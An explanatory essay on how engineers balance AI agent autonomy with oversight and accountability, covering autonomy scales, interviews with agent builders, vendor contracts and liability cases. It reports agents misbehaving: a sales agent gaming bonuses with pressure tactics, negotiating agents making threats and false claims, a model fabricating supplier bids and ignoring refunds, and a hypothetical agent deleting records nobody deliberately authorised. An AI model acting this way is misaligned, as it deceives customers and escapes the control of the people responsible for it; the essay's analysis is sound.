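# How AI Engineers Weigh Autonomy Against Oversight and Accountability

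## What autonomy, oversight and accountability mean when a system acts alone

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a database, an email account or a command line. A program that opens a database and deletes a record is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only recommends the deletion is not. The engineers who build agents decide how much a system may do before a person checks its work, and that decision largely determines who will be able to answer for the result if it does harm.

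In a hypothetical case, a distributor of machine parts buys a maintenance agent from a software firm. The distributor's operations manager gives the agent the goal of tidying the supplier database before the month-end payments. A database administrator has already given it permission to delete records, because the old script it replaced had that permission. The agent starts at one in the morning, compares names and addresses, and deletes 300 records that it classifies as duplicates. Forty of those deletions are mistakes, because the records belong to separate branches of firms that trade under one name. An on-call engineer could have stopped the job from her phone, but she was asleep and received no alert. By nine o'clock orders are failing, and a supplier has called to ask why its account is missing.

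The manager set the goal and the administrator gave the permission. The engineer could have stopped the work, at least in principle. So could the software firm if, months earlier, it had made the agent pause before any deletion. The sequence of events does not settle the separate question of who must explain the loss to the supplier.

System autonomy is how much a system decides and does without a person's decision. Philosophers have long used "autonomy" to mean a person's capacity to act on her own thoughts and motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) points out that computer scientists instead mean a machine's ability to carry out complex tasks for long periods without a human in the loop. The maintenance agent has plenty of autonomy in this second sense, which doesn't require it to have motives of its own.

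Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, direct, stop or correct what a system does. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, a paper on AI hazards, says that the degree of automation determines how much an operator can find out about the system's behaviour and how far she can intervene. The engineer on call, for example, had a stop button but no sign that she should press it. Engineers therefore may not be able to settle how autonomous a system should be and add oversight afterwards.

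Accountability is the obligation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens described it as a relation between an actor and a forum, a person or body that can question the actor, pass judgement and perhaps impose a penalty. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) apply his account to machine learning and use it to ask who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. For the distributor, "for what" is fairly easy to answer (forty records and the orders that failed). "To whom" is harder, since the supplier, the distributor's directors and an auditor would each want a different explanation.

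Causing a harm does not by itself make anyone accountable for it. The agent caused the deletions, but Cooper and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, in which blame requires fault as well as causation. They liken blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Conversely, a company officer who never touched the database may have to answer for the deletions because of her position, or because she is the one able to explain them.

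According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Floridi and Sanders argue that people can hold an artificial agent accountable if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive, and can deal with its bad behaviour by modifying or deleting it. The philosopher Johnson objects that this draws attention away from the people who build and deploy such systems. If accountability includes giving the person harmed an explanation, Johnson has the better case. Deleting the maintenance agent might prevent another bad night, but the supplier would still have nobody to ask for an explanation.

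Legal liability is narrower than accountability. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described liability as a search for someone to blame and to pay compensation, after which no one else is held responsible, whereas accountability applies to everyone involved. The software firm's licence may disclaim any duty to pay for lost data, but the firm would still need to explain why it sold a product that deletes records without pausing.

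### Who decides and who acts

Engineers need a finer measure than "autonomous" or "not autonomous". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a level of automation as the way the parts of a task are divided between a person and a machine. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) adapted a five-level scale by the automation researchers Endsley and Kiris for a survey of software developers who use AI in their work. The last column below applies that scale to the distributor's database.

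| Level | Who decides | Who acts | The database job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | The person | The person | An employee finds and deletes duplicates by hand |
| 2. Decision support | The person | The person, on the AI's suggestions | The AI lists likely duplicates and an employee deletes them |
| 3. Consensual | The person | The AI, subject to the person's sign-off | The agent prepares the deletions, which take effect only when an employee approves |
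| 4. Monitored | The AI, unless the person vetoes | The AI | The agent deletes records unless an employee stops it |
| 5. Full | The AI | The AI | The agent deletes records with little or no human involvement |

Two steps on this scale matter more than the others. The action boundary lies between levels 2 and 3, where the AI moves from only suggesting work to doing it with a person's sign-off. The decision boundary lies between levels 3 and 4, where the sign-off is no longer required and becomes an optional veto. An approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person agrees to its next action, holds a system at level 3. At level 4, called monitored autonomy, the agent acts unless a person, or in some designs an automatic check, stops it. So if the person does nothing, the records stay where they are at level 3 but disappear at level 4.

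The overnight agent was nominally at level 4 because the engineer had a veto, but it ran at level 5 while she slept. It had crossed both boundaries, quite possibly without anyone at the distributor deciding that it should. The administrator copied an old permission, and the manager set a deadline.

A level therefore describes a particular job under particular conditions, and only loosely a product. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, cites a 2025 publication for the claim that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, though classifications already include them. That claim concerns whole systems, and a single routine can run at level 5 if nobody with a veto is available to use it.

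Level numbers also differ between scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, from operator at the bottom to approver at level 4 and observer at level 5. The agent contacts an approver when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch. The distributor's engineer has a log and a stop button, so she would be an observer, and her arrangement would be level 5 on this scale but level 4 on the one above.

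A single number also hides differences within a job. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) uses ten levels, each assigning four functions separately to the human or the computer: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Choudhuri and colleagues preferred one ordered scale because it let them compare very different tasks, which is reasonable for a survey, but a designer should still consider the parts of a job separately. Searching for duplicates harms nobody, so the distributor could leave the search at level 5 and hold the deletions at level 3.

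### Why saving labour and answering for the result conflict

Under that arrangement, somebody has to read 300 proposed deletions, and the job has to wait until morning. Crossing the decision boundary saves this labour, which designers have long wanted to do. Kaber and Endsley, writing about process plants and aircraft, observed that designers gave computers as many tasks as possible to reduce operators' workload and, with it, the number of staff.

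It is less clear how much of the saving depends on dropping the sign-off. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment in which people identified targets with the help of drones. Participants performed better and reported less stress and workload when the automation needed their consent to act, or acted unless they vetoed it, than at the two lower levels of autonomy. Stress was slightly higher under veto than under consent. The researchers suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that people felt uneasy supervising choices they were still responsible for. One participant complained of "not having any control and just reviewing".

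An older experiment had similar results. Kaber and Endsley had thirty university students clear moving targets from a screen at each of their ten levels of automation. The students cleared more targets when the computer helped carry out actions they had chosen than when they worked by hand. When the computer also helped devise the strategy, they cleared fewer than when they devised it alone. Both experiments used simple, simulated tasks, which are very different from the work of an agent that plans for itself and acts across a company's systems. Still, they suggest that much of the benefit of automation comes from having the computer help carry out actions, which it can do while people still approve them.

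Accountability requires a person who knew enough and could have intervened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, usually with some control over it; she must have been able to foresee the possible consequences; and she must have been free to act otherwise. The engineer on call meets these conditions poorly. She had a button but did not know that the agent was deleting anything, and she could hardly have stayed awake every night in case it did. If nobody else meets the conditions either, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. If the distributor blames the engineer anyway, she becomes a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

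Waking her up would only partly help. People who watch a machine and seldom act themselves tend to lose track of what it is doing, and in time they lose the skill to take over. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine so well that the pilot did not know about the problem until the autopilot itself gave out. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it just above the Pacific. But in Kaber and Endsley's experiment, the students let the most targets slip past when they worked entirely by hand, so the results do not support simply returning everything to people. An employee who checks thousands of supplier records alone will also delete some by mistake, though the distributor would at least know whom to ask about them.

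### The problem of many hands

If the distributor tried in good faith to find the person responsible, it would probably find several. Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in her 1996 paper "Accountability in a Computerized Society". She argued that when many people contribute to a computer system, the most visible and immediate causes of a mishap often lie somewhere other than where people made the decisions. The difficulty arises at four levels. No individual makes every development decision in the organisations that produce software. Within them, separate groups of engineers write different parts and borrow code from outsiders. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable or fit together badly. Hardware can fail too, and investigators may be unable to tell whether the fault lay in the code, the machine or the connection between them.

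The classic case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. Each person's negligence might not have been fatal without the others'.

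Machine learning increases the number of parties who may share responsibility. A firm that sells a maintenance agent may well rely on a model that another company trained for general use, and Cooper and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the gap between general design and specific deployment. The model's developer may be partly to blame if it never made clear what the model was suitable for. They also describe an excuse that earlier software makers could not use so easily. A statistical system has an expected error rate, so its maker can present each error as something everyone knew would happen. If the software firm had promised 85 per cent accuracy, it could point out that forty mistakes in 300 deletions is slightly better than it promised.

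Even so, someone may still be accountable. Many of the people involved could have acted differently, and Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through the development process as a technical problem that engineers can address. With agents, part of that work looks manageable. A good log would show that the agent deleted a given record at 1.14 a.m. under a permission that the administrator had granted. People would still have to debate whether the administrator should have known better than to grant it, because no log can settle that.

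### Builders, customers and supervisors

The example involves three roles, which differ in what they control. The builder, here the software firm, designs, develops or sells an agent for others to use. The customer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its task and permissions. In the example this is the distributor, acting through its manager and administrator. The supervisor watches or approves the agent's work, as the engineer on call was supposed to do. One person can hold more than one role. For example, a freelance programmer who runs a coding agent on her own laptop sets its permissions and also approves its commands.

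Findings about developers who use AI, engineers who build agents, and the customers who run those agents do not transfer directly from one group to another. Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers how much of their own work they would hand to an AI. A developer may keep a task because she enjoys it, or because her colleagues will come to her when it breaks, but a builder has no such attachment to a customer's bookkeeping. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, studied practitioners who work on agents. Builders choose defaults for many customers, usually without seeing the data on which the agent will run, and they have a product to sell. A developer who would never let an AI change her own code without review might willingly build a tool that lets other people skip the review. Even if builders believe that a person should approve every deletion, we learn little from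 that about whether the customer will read the list before approving it.

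## How eleven agent builders reasoned about the same dilemmas

Roberts and Zarrin interviewed eleven people who design, develop, market or sell AI agents, and asked them to talk through the same three hypothetical problems. They wanted to know why builders choose as they do, which an earlier and much larger survey had not answered.

### The survey that came first

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a sample of 743 members of the US public, matched to the census, along with 755 crowdworkers of the kind who label data for AI models and 175 AI practitioners. Respondents picked the five values they thought most important in AI systems from a list of twelve. They also rated some of the values for a particular system and said which should take priority when two conflicted. Among the public, 76 per cent picked safety.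 Practitioners picked safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

Practitioners also rated most of the values as less important. The gap was widest for accountability, narrowly ahead of transparency, even after the researchers adjusted for the scenario and for respondents' age, gender, race and politics. The low rating could mean that practitioners care less about accountability, in which case they may be less likely to volunteer to answer for their products. It could also mean only that they think accountability matters less for the systems in the questions. Most of the practitioners had responded to an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical.

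The systems in the survey already acted without a person deciding. In one scenario, a bank's system automatically rejects thousands of loan applications. Respondents rated how much fairness or accountability mattered for that system, but the researchers did not ask them whether a loan officer should see the rejections before they went out.

Jakesch and colleagues wrote that small interview studies should complement their survey, which had not explored how people understood the values. Later surveys strengthened the case for interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found four surveys that compared how practitioners ranked such values. Privacy came first in all four, but fairness and transparency ranked high in two and lower in the other two. Rankings that vary this much between samples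 don't reliably predict what a builder will do with a particular agent.

### The sales agent and the dial

Each interview covered ten questions in thirty minutes, which left participants less than three minutes per question. The group included three product managers and a designer as well as software engineers, an engineering manager and an applied scientist, so their answers are not the views of engineers alone.

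The interviewer asked participants to assume that the people setting up each agent fully understood how it would work. This assumption removes much of the difficulty in the case of the distributor's database, where the administrator did not have that understanding. It also makes it easier to hold the customer responsible, since someone who fully understands an agent can fairly answer for what it does.

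In the first scenario, a company tells a sales agent to make as many sales as possible each quarter. The company later complains to the builder that all its sellers are earning the maximum bonus because the agent seems to have found a way to "beat" the system. The interviewer asks what the builder should do.

Roberts and Zarrin sorted the answers into three frameworks, or ways of interpreting a situation, reasoning about it and justifying a decision. Customer-centric answers appeal to the law, business results and the customer's right to choose. Design-centric answers appeal to technical safeguards, transparency and human oversight. Ethics-centric answers appeal to moral duty and the good of society, beyond what the law or company policy requires. The published quotations illustrate the frameworks, but most are not linked to a stated question, so we can only infer which step of the scenario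 a quotation refers to.

On the bonuses, a customer-centric builder would probably say that the agent did what the company told it to do, and that the company should change either the goal or the bonus rules, since it chose both, perhaps with the builder's help in making the change. Participant 4, a software engineer, stated the general principle: "You can't put any type of responsibility on the tool". The engineer compared agents to Microsoft's note-taking program: "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the sales agent, unlike OneNote, chose its own tactics, and the company learned of the result only when it paid the bonuses.

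A design-centric builder would look for the fault in the agent. Participant 3, an engineering manager, wanted "a mechanism in the agent itself" to detect a bad strategy, and thought the agent should adapt to feedback. Somebody would still have to define a bad strategy, because an agent instructed only to sell would treat full bonuses as a success. An ethics-centric builder would presumably ask how the agent had made the sales, since the only known harm so far is to the company's bonus budget and that gives little basis for an ethical judgment.

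The interviewer then explains that the agent does this by exaggerating, pressing people to decide quickly, following up often and disparaging competitors. None of this is illegal or fraudulent, but complaints rise sharply and the company starts losing customers.

All three frameworks probably support restraining the agent here. Participant 2, a product manager who usually reasoned from the customer's interests, said that revenue was important to a business "but so is customer satisfaction". By that reasoning, the tactics are a commercial mistake. A design-centric builder might limit the number of follow-ups, or make the agent hand over to a person when complaints rise. Participant 1, another product manager, would not accept the tactics just because they were legal: "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong".

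The frameworks would lead to different advice if the pressure worked and nobody complained. The customer-centric reason for restraint would largely disappear, and a safeguard that relied on complaints would have nothing to detect, but Participant 1's objection would still apply. A survey that recorded only the advice would have missed this difference, which is the best argument for asking builders to explain their reasoning.

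Real agents may also behave worse than the one in the scenario. *EvoEmo* (2025) describes simulated price negotiations in which seller agents, optimised for their payoff, learned to threaten price rises. It also reports false claims about a product's condition.

According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 earned a record balance in a simulated vending business while fabricating supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. All three kinds of builders would presumably object to fabricated bids, so the interviewer had to keep the sales agent within the law to bring out their differences.

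In the last part of the scenario, the builder discovers that the agent's tactics closely match those of some of the more effective human sellers. A colleague argues that the customer can better choose among legal tactics, and proposes a dial that lets each customer adjust the agent's aggression. The interviewer asks whether the dial changes the participant's answer, where the builder should set a limit, and whether an agent should meet a higher standard than a person.

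The dial suits the customer-centric framework well. Participant 2 thought that builders should act on their own values but that customers were often "just closer to the decision-making process". Even so, Participant 2 made an explicitly ethical argument at this point, which Roberts and Zarrin attributed to its fit with the long-term interests of the customer and the company. Design-centric builders also favour settings that customers can change, so they might accept the dial but restrict its range and ship it at a low setting. Participant 6, the applied scientist, said, "We should have a higher standard using AI compared to human intelligence", which suggests a minimum standard that no customer could switch off.

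The company that bought the agent would control the dial, not the people being pressured to buy. The builder would still be involved, having chosen the dial's range and starting point. If the agent bullied someone into a purchase at the highest setting, the company could blame the builder for offering that setting, and the builder could blame the company for choosing it.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a design-centric approach in Javo, a sales agent that Tannenbaum's company tested on 100 websites. The company trained Javo not to offer discounts outside a site's policy or make claims missing from the catalogue, and to hand over to a person on request. A filter also checked prices, discounts and policy statements before buyers saw them. Tannenbaum reports that revenue per visitor was 10 per cent higher than with no agent, and that complaints and unsupported claims stayed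 within preset limits. These are the vendor's own figures and need independent confirmation. The safeguards don't require an employee to approve each message, so they depend heavily on the builder anticipating what could go wrong.

### Work schedules and suppliers

In the second scenario, an agent assigns jobs to field workers based on their past performance, location and availability. Some workers get more jobs than others, and the imbalance may grow. Participants then learn that customers use the agent's recommendations to set performance measures that affect bonuses, promotions and dismissals. The agent turns out to favour men, younger workers and people without children, and some of the affected workers go to the press. Participant 6 said that a correlation with gender, parental status or age "shows that it is unfair".

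Participant 8, a software engineer, said of an agent's suggestions that "it needs to be a human being that makes the final decision". The remark fits the scheduling case best, though that is again an inference. It is the clearest statement about oversight in the published quotations. This requirement would keep an agent at level 2 or 3, below the decision boundary, on the five-level scale used for the distributor's database.

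In the procurement scenario, a customer's agent starts moving orders to suppliers with lower emissions because the builder has added a sustainability metric. Costs rise, deliveries slow, and the customer, who doesn't know about the metric, reports a bug. Participants respond first as an employee, then as an executive who must decide whether to make the metric compulsory, on by default or off by default, and finally as a citizen. The scenario is awkward for a customer-centric builder, because the customer can hardly be held responsible for a choice the builder made without telling them.

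### How far the interviews can be trusted

Most participants kept one dominant framework throughout, and few combined all three. Participant 1, for example, gave ethics-centric answers to eight of the ten questions. When participants borrowed from another framework, they usually did so to support their own, as Participant 2 did when discussing the dial.

Roberts and Zarrin designed the scenarios so that the twelve values from the survey would conflict, and expected participants to reason with those values. Most participants seldom did, and many talked instead about the law, company policy and business practice. By contrast, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, say that software practitioners mostly approach the ethics of agents through principles, which they find hard to apply. Both accounts could be right if builders know the principles but don't use them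 when a customer is complaining. Deng and colleagues likewise found that practitioners may recognise such values without giving them priority in their daily work.

The finding also depends on what counts as citing a value. Participant 6's remark about unfairness is clearly an appeal to fairness, one of the twelve values, and the design-centric framework's definition includes transparency. It is probably safer to conclude that participants rarely described their reasoning as a trade-off between named values.

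The coding is a larger weakness. Roberts and Zarrin acknowledge that it was interpretive, that some answers could fit several frameworks, and that expectations from earlier research may have influenced both the questions and the analysis. They did not check whether different coders agreed, and they recommend that future studies do so. Compliance also appears in the descriptions of both the customer-centric and the design-centric frameworks, so a participant who said "check that it complies" could end up in either group.

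The table of frameworks uses remarks by Participant 3, an engineering manager, to illustrate design-centric reasoning, but the discussion says that the same person "remained Customer-focused". The word "remained" suggests that this participant did not give both kinds of answer, although one person can. In a group of eleven, reclassifying one participant changes the proportions by nine percentage points.

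The apparent consistency may also have more ordinary explanations. The questions in each scenario build on one another, and people who have just defended a position tend to stick to it. The frameworks could still be real, but a coder who has already decided that someone is ethics-centric may interpret the next answer that way. A second coder could have tested for this bias by reading the answers in random order without knowing who gave them.

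Eleven is a small sample even for this kind of research, since the interview studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed averaged 27 participants. Eleven interviews can show that some builders reason in a particular way, but not how common that reasoning is or which jobs encourage it. Roberts and Zarrin tentatively suggest that technical staff leaned towards design-centric answers, while product and project staff split between the customer-centric and ethics-centric frameworks. The individuals they describe fit this pattern poorly. The three product managers each had a different dominant framework, and a software engineer made the comparison with OneNote.

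They also advise companies to use all three frameworks when making decisions, so that colleagues can catch what others miss. This is sensible enough, but they interviewed people one at a time, so they have no evidence that mixed teams decide better. A team could just as easily hear all three arguments and then do what its largest customer wants.

The interviewer never asked directly about oversight, which is the main difficulty in judging participants' views on it. None of the ten scripted questions was about whether an agent should wait for a person's approval or who should compensate someone it harms, so a participant who did not mention approval may not have thought of it. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which directly addresses accountability for agents' actions, were more definite. One said that if an agent is going to change settings on machinery, "there has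 to be a human validation".

The word "autonomy" can also be misread. Jakesch and colleagues defined it as giving people choices and control over their lives, and Roberts and Zarrin adopted that definition. It therefore means the worker's choice in the scheduling scenario and the customer's choice in the customer-centric framework. All three groups in the survey preferred safety to autonomy, meaning they were willing to limit people's choices to reduce risk. Their preference doesn't show how much they thought an agent should do without a person's decision.

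### From three frameworks to four views

Builders can take at least four views on how much an agent may do alone. They can leave the decision and the responsibility to the customer, require a person to approve consequential actions, let the agent act within limits, or decline to build some kinds of autonomy. These views concern what to build, so they only loosely match the three frameworks, which describe how people justify a choice.

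The customer-centric framework comes closest to a single view, which is that the customer decides and is accountable for the result. Some software contracts assign decisions and responsibility the same way. Design-centric reasoning can support either approval or limits. Participant 8 wanted a person to make the final decision, while Participant 3 wanted the agent to detect its own bad strategies. Both approaches rely on safeguards but lead to very different products.

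Participants 1 and 6, whose reasoning was ethics-centric, wanted agents to meet a higher standard than the law or human practice requires. Neither is quoted as saying that some autonomy should not be built. A builder could agree with both and still sell an agent that works unsupervised all night, provided it treated people well.

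## The view that the customer decides and answers for the result

The distributor knows things about its supplier database that no software firm could know, such as whether it was backed up the night before, how many suppliers share a trading name, and whether duplicates left until the month-end payments could lead the accounts department to pay an invoice twice. A distributor with hourly backups can reasonably let an agent delete records unsupervised, but one without backups can't. If the software firm, which sells to both, required a signature for every deletion, the first distributor would have to wait for approvals it didn't need, and the delay might leave duplicates in place long enough to cause double payments.

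The best reason for letting the customer decide how much an agent does alone is that the customer answers for the result. It seems fair that the customer should answer for the losses, since it picks the task, grants the permissions and keeps whatever the agent saves in labour. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Jerry Caviston, who runs the software company Archive360, accepts that a provider may share responsibility for a defect, but says a business that has let an agent into its own systems can't simply blame the provider for a bad result. This principle suits people who sell software, but American law leans the same way. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US common law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

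A builder who overrides a customer also substitutes their own values for the customer's. In the procurement scenario that Roberts and Zarrin put to builders, a company paid more and waited longer for its orders because the builder had added a sustainability metric. Someone who cares about emissions can still think the company should have decided whether to add it. A builder who refuses to let a customer run an agent overnight likewise imposes their own view of which risks are worth taking, and the customer-centric interviewees would probably object for the same reason.

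### How products hand over the decision

Builders put this view into practice through configurable autonomy, which lets the customer set how much the agent does before asking. The maintenance agent might offer three settings: ask before every deletion, ask only before deleting more than fifty records, or never ask. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Developers of a configurable product pass that choice to the customer.

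*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework, ties an agent's "Allowed Autonomy Level" to how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for it. At the lowest of five levels, the agent performs a bounded task only when a person calls it. At level 3, it carries out several steps while people supervise and can interrupt or reverse the work. At level 4, it pursues goals people set, within fixed constraints, and at level 5 the organisation delegates operational authority to it. Moving from level 3 to level 5 therefore replaces supervision during the work with rules that people write beforehand. The paper predicts that most real applications will stay at the first three levels.

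By this reasoning, a distributor that turns off the agent's questions has accepted more responsibility for the result. That is fair if someone chose to turn them off, but the distributor's administrator only copied a permission from an old script. Defaults matter for the same reason. If the builder ships the agent set to "never ask", it has in effect decided for every customer who never opens the settings page. When the default is "ask every time", a customer has to choose to change it, and an investigator can trace that choice to a person and a date.

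A setting can also transfer responsibility without making the work any safer. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on design for regulated environments, points out that an agent's autonomy setting determines whether a person must approve an action, while the tool and how difficult rollback is in practice determine whether anyone can undo it. If the administrator ticked a box accepting responsibility for every deletion, the records would be no easier to restore. The software firm could have made them easier to restore, perhaps by having the agent hide duplicates for thirty days before removing them.

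### What the contracts say

In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 terms of service and related documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, including OpenAI, GitHub, Anthropic and Cursor. Two researchers read the documents independently and coded the clauses on ownership, responsibility and liability, the provider's use of data, and automated or delegated use. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

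Providers usually pass any rights they have in generated code to users and make users responsible for checking it. OpenAI tells users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review "as appropriate". GitHub requires Copilot users to ensure that suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Replit warns that its generated code may be wrong and accepts no liability for the accuracy of content on its service.

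Many of the contracts also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses if a claim arises, and often the user makes that promise to the provider. Replit's users must cover any loss that Replit suffers because of their use of the platform. Cursor's users must defend its maker, Anysphere, against claims over unauthorised use, broken laws or content they submit. JetBrains requires an indemnity for claims relating to outputs as well as inputs, so a user may have to cover claims over code that JetBrains' own product wrote. OpenAI protects enterprise customers against some claims about output, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant citation, filtering or safety features, so that protection depends partly on something the customer controls.

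Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) is unusually explicit about agents. It defines "Actions" to include software manipulation, data processing and system interactions, makes the user responsible for all of them, and warns that they may not "operate as you intended". Under the terms, users should not rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. The terms cap Anthropic's total liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater.

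Treude mainly criticizes the documents for treating delegation to an agent as ordinary use of a tool. Under these terms, a developer who accepts a single suggested line has the same responsibility for the result as one who asks an agent to fix a bug and comes back to find changes in forty files. Treude thinks this arrangement made sense when a person did most of the work and the AI was a sophisticated autocomplete. For agents, he proposes recording separately who initiated an action, who approved the plan, who executed the change and who merged or deployed it.

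The pattern is probably real, though the evidence is a little weaker than "nine providers" suggests. Treude quotes nothing in the findings from Amazon Web Services, whose only document in the collection is a service level agreement from 2023. The collection also mixes consumer and business terms. Companies write such terms to limit their legal liability, so the terms are poor evidence of what the engineers who build the tools consider fair.

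Business terms can differ in detail but assign responsibility in much the same way. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for judging where human review is appropriate and for all activity under its account. Anthropic promises to defend the customer against claims that the customer's authorised use infringes intellectual property, but not against other claims. Apart from indemnities, neither side is liable for lost data or for more than the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

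If the software firm built its maintenance agent on Claude under these terms, the firm would be the customer and would have to judge where review was needed. It could then write the same duty into its licence with the distributor. The duty can pass down a chain of contracts in this way until it reaches a company that cannot pass it on.

Holding the customer responsible seems to be common practice. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, written for UK businesses, says that suppliers usually refuse to guarantee that an agent will act accurately, and that contracts typically place the risk on the customer. Dickinson Wright reports that a large provider, which it does not name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

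Providers still keep some control over the decision. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) sets requirements for high-risk uses and guidelines for agents, and the company monitors use and may limit or suspend a customer's access. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) adds controls for cases where Claude autonomously takes physical actions. These rules may be wise, but a provider that restricts what its customers do with an agent cannot reasonably claim that the customer alone decided.

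### Whether existing management is enough

In 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of academics and practitioners whether holding AI agents accountable requires new management approaches. According to the Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, 69 per cent agreed or strongly agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. These percentages describe the opinions of experts the organisers invited, not those of the 1,221 executives they surveyed separately that spring.

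Panellists who agreed thought agents are too fast, opaque or independent for methods designed around people and predictable software. Jai Ganesh of Harman International said managers leave many limits unstated and rely on an employee's judgement, whereas an agent needs explicit rules for what it may decide and when it must refer a case to someone. Yan Chow of Automation Anywhere said proving causation and fault becomes very difficult. Shelley McKinley, GitHub's chief legal officer, wanted companies to redesign their processes so people can trace and audit an AI's decisions and intervene in them.

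Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at IAG, replied that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they cannot fully predict, and remain accountable by setting boundaries, checking outcomes and monitoring the work. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai said that society already governs fast, complex systems such as nuclear power, algorithmic trading and aviation, and suspected that calls for new models often help companies avoid naming one accountable person. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF rejected the idea that software could be accountable, and placed accountability on the people who make and deploy it.

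Dias's comparison is the most natural support for the customer view, since nobody would excuse the distributor if an employee had deleted the records. But an employee who saw two suppliers with the same name and different addresses might have asked before deleting one, and would have borne some of the blame if she hadn't. An agent bears none, so her share has to go to somebody else, and we can't tell from the comparison whether that should be her manager or the firm that built the agent.

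The two camps disagree mostly about methods, so they are closer than they appear from the percentages. McKinley, for example, wanted responsibility shared between creators, who should build in transparency and oversight, and users, who should deploy agents responsibly and monitor them. But Treude found that the Copilot terms of McKinley's own company place full responsibility for suggestions on users. A contract can assign legal risk to one party while both have wider duties, but in a dispute it would count for more than McKinley's remarks to the panel.

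### What the customer does not control

The software firm, not the distributor, largely determined how often the agent would mistake a branch for a duplicate, along with the default settings and the contents of the log. The firm may also change the product after the sale. In *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), Mayer Brown expects disputes over updates that make an agent less accurate. A distributor that tested its agent carefully in March could have a worse one in June without having chosen the update.

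Customers also may not get the information they need to decide well. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat as they stood in November 2025. None clearly described the service's functions or gave any assurance of accuracy, and all six disclaimed warranties. The terms still made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the provider's rules. The researchers conclude that consumers have responsibilities they cannot fulfil in practice. The study left out enterprise accounts. A large company with good lawyers can presumably demand test results and better terms, but a parts distributor may not have enough bargaining power to do so.

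The duty to check results fits especially badly with an agent that works overnight, because the customer is paying not to have to check. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Broke the Software Contract* describes sales presentations that emphasise automation and better decisions, followed by contracts that require customers to validate all the output.

"The customer" is also several people. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) notes that the person who works with an AI system may not be the one who chose its autonomy level, benefits from it or bears institutional responsibility for it. The distributor's engineer is in this position. If the company disciplines her for the deletions, it blames someone who made none of the choices that justified holding the customer responsible.

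The contract may settle what the distributor and the software firm owe each other, but it cannot remove the claim of the supplier whose account disappeared, because the supplier never agreed to it. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) discusses *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot told a passenger that he or she could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused the refund. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on its website.

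That decision supports half of the customer view, namely that a business that deploys an AI system to the public must answer to the public for it. It does not show that the builder should escape liability. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Google had both built and deployed the system, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between two companies. Dickinson Wright describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that the vendor of an AI hiring tool was itself liable for discrimination. A bill that two US senators announced in October 2026 would go further and expose both builders and the businesses that run agents to civil and criminal liability when agents hack other systems.

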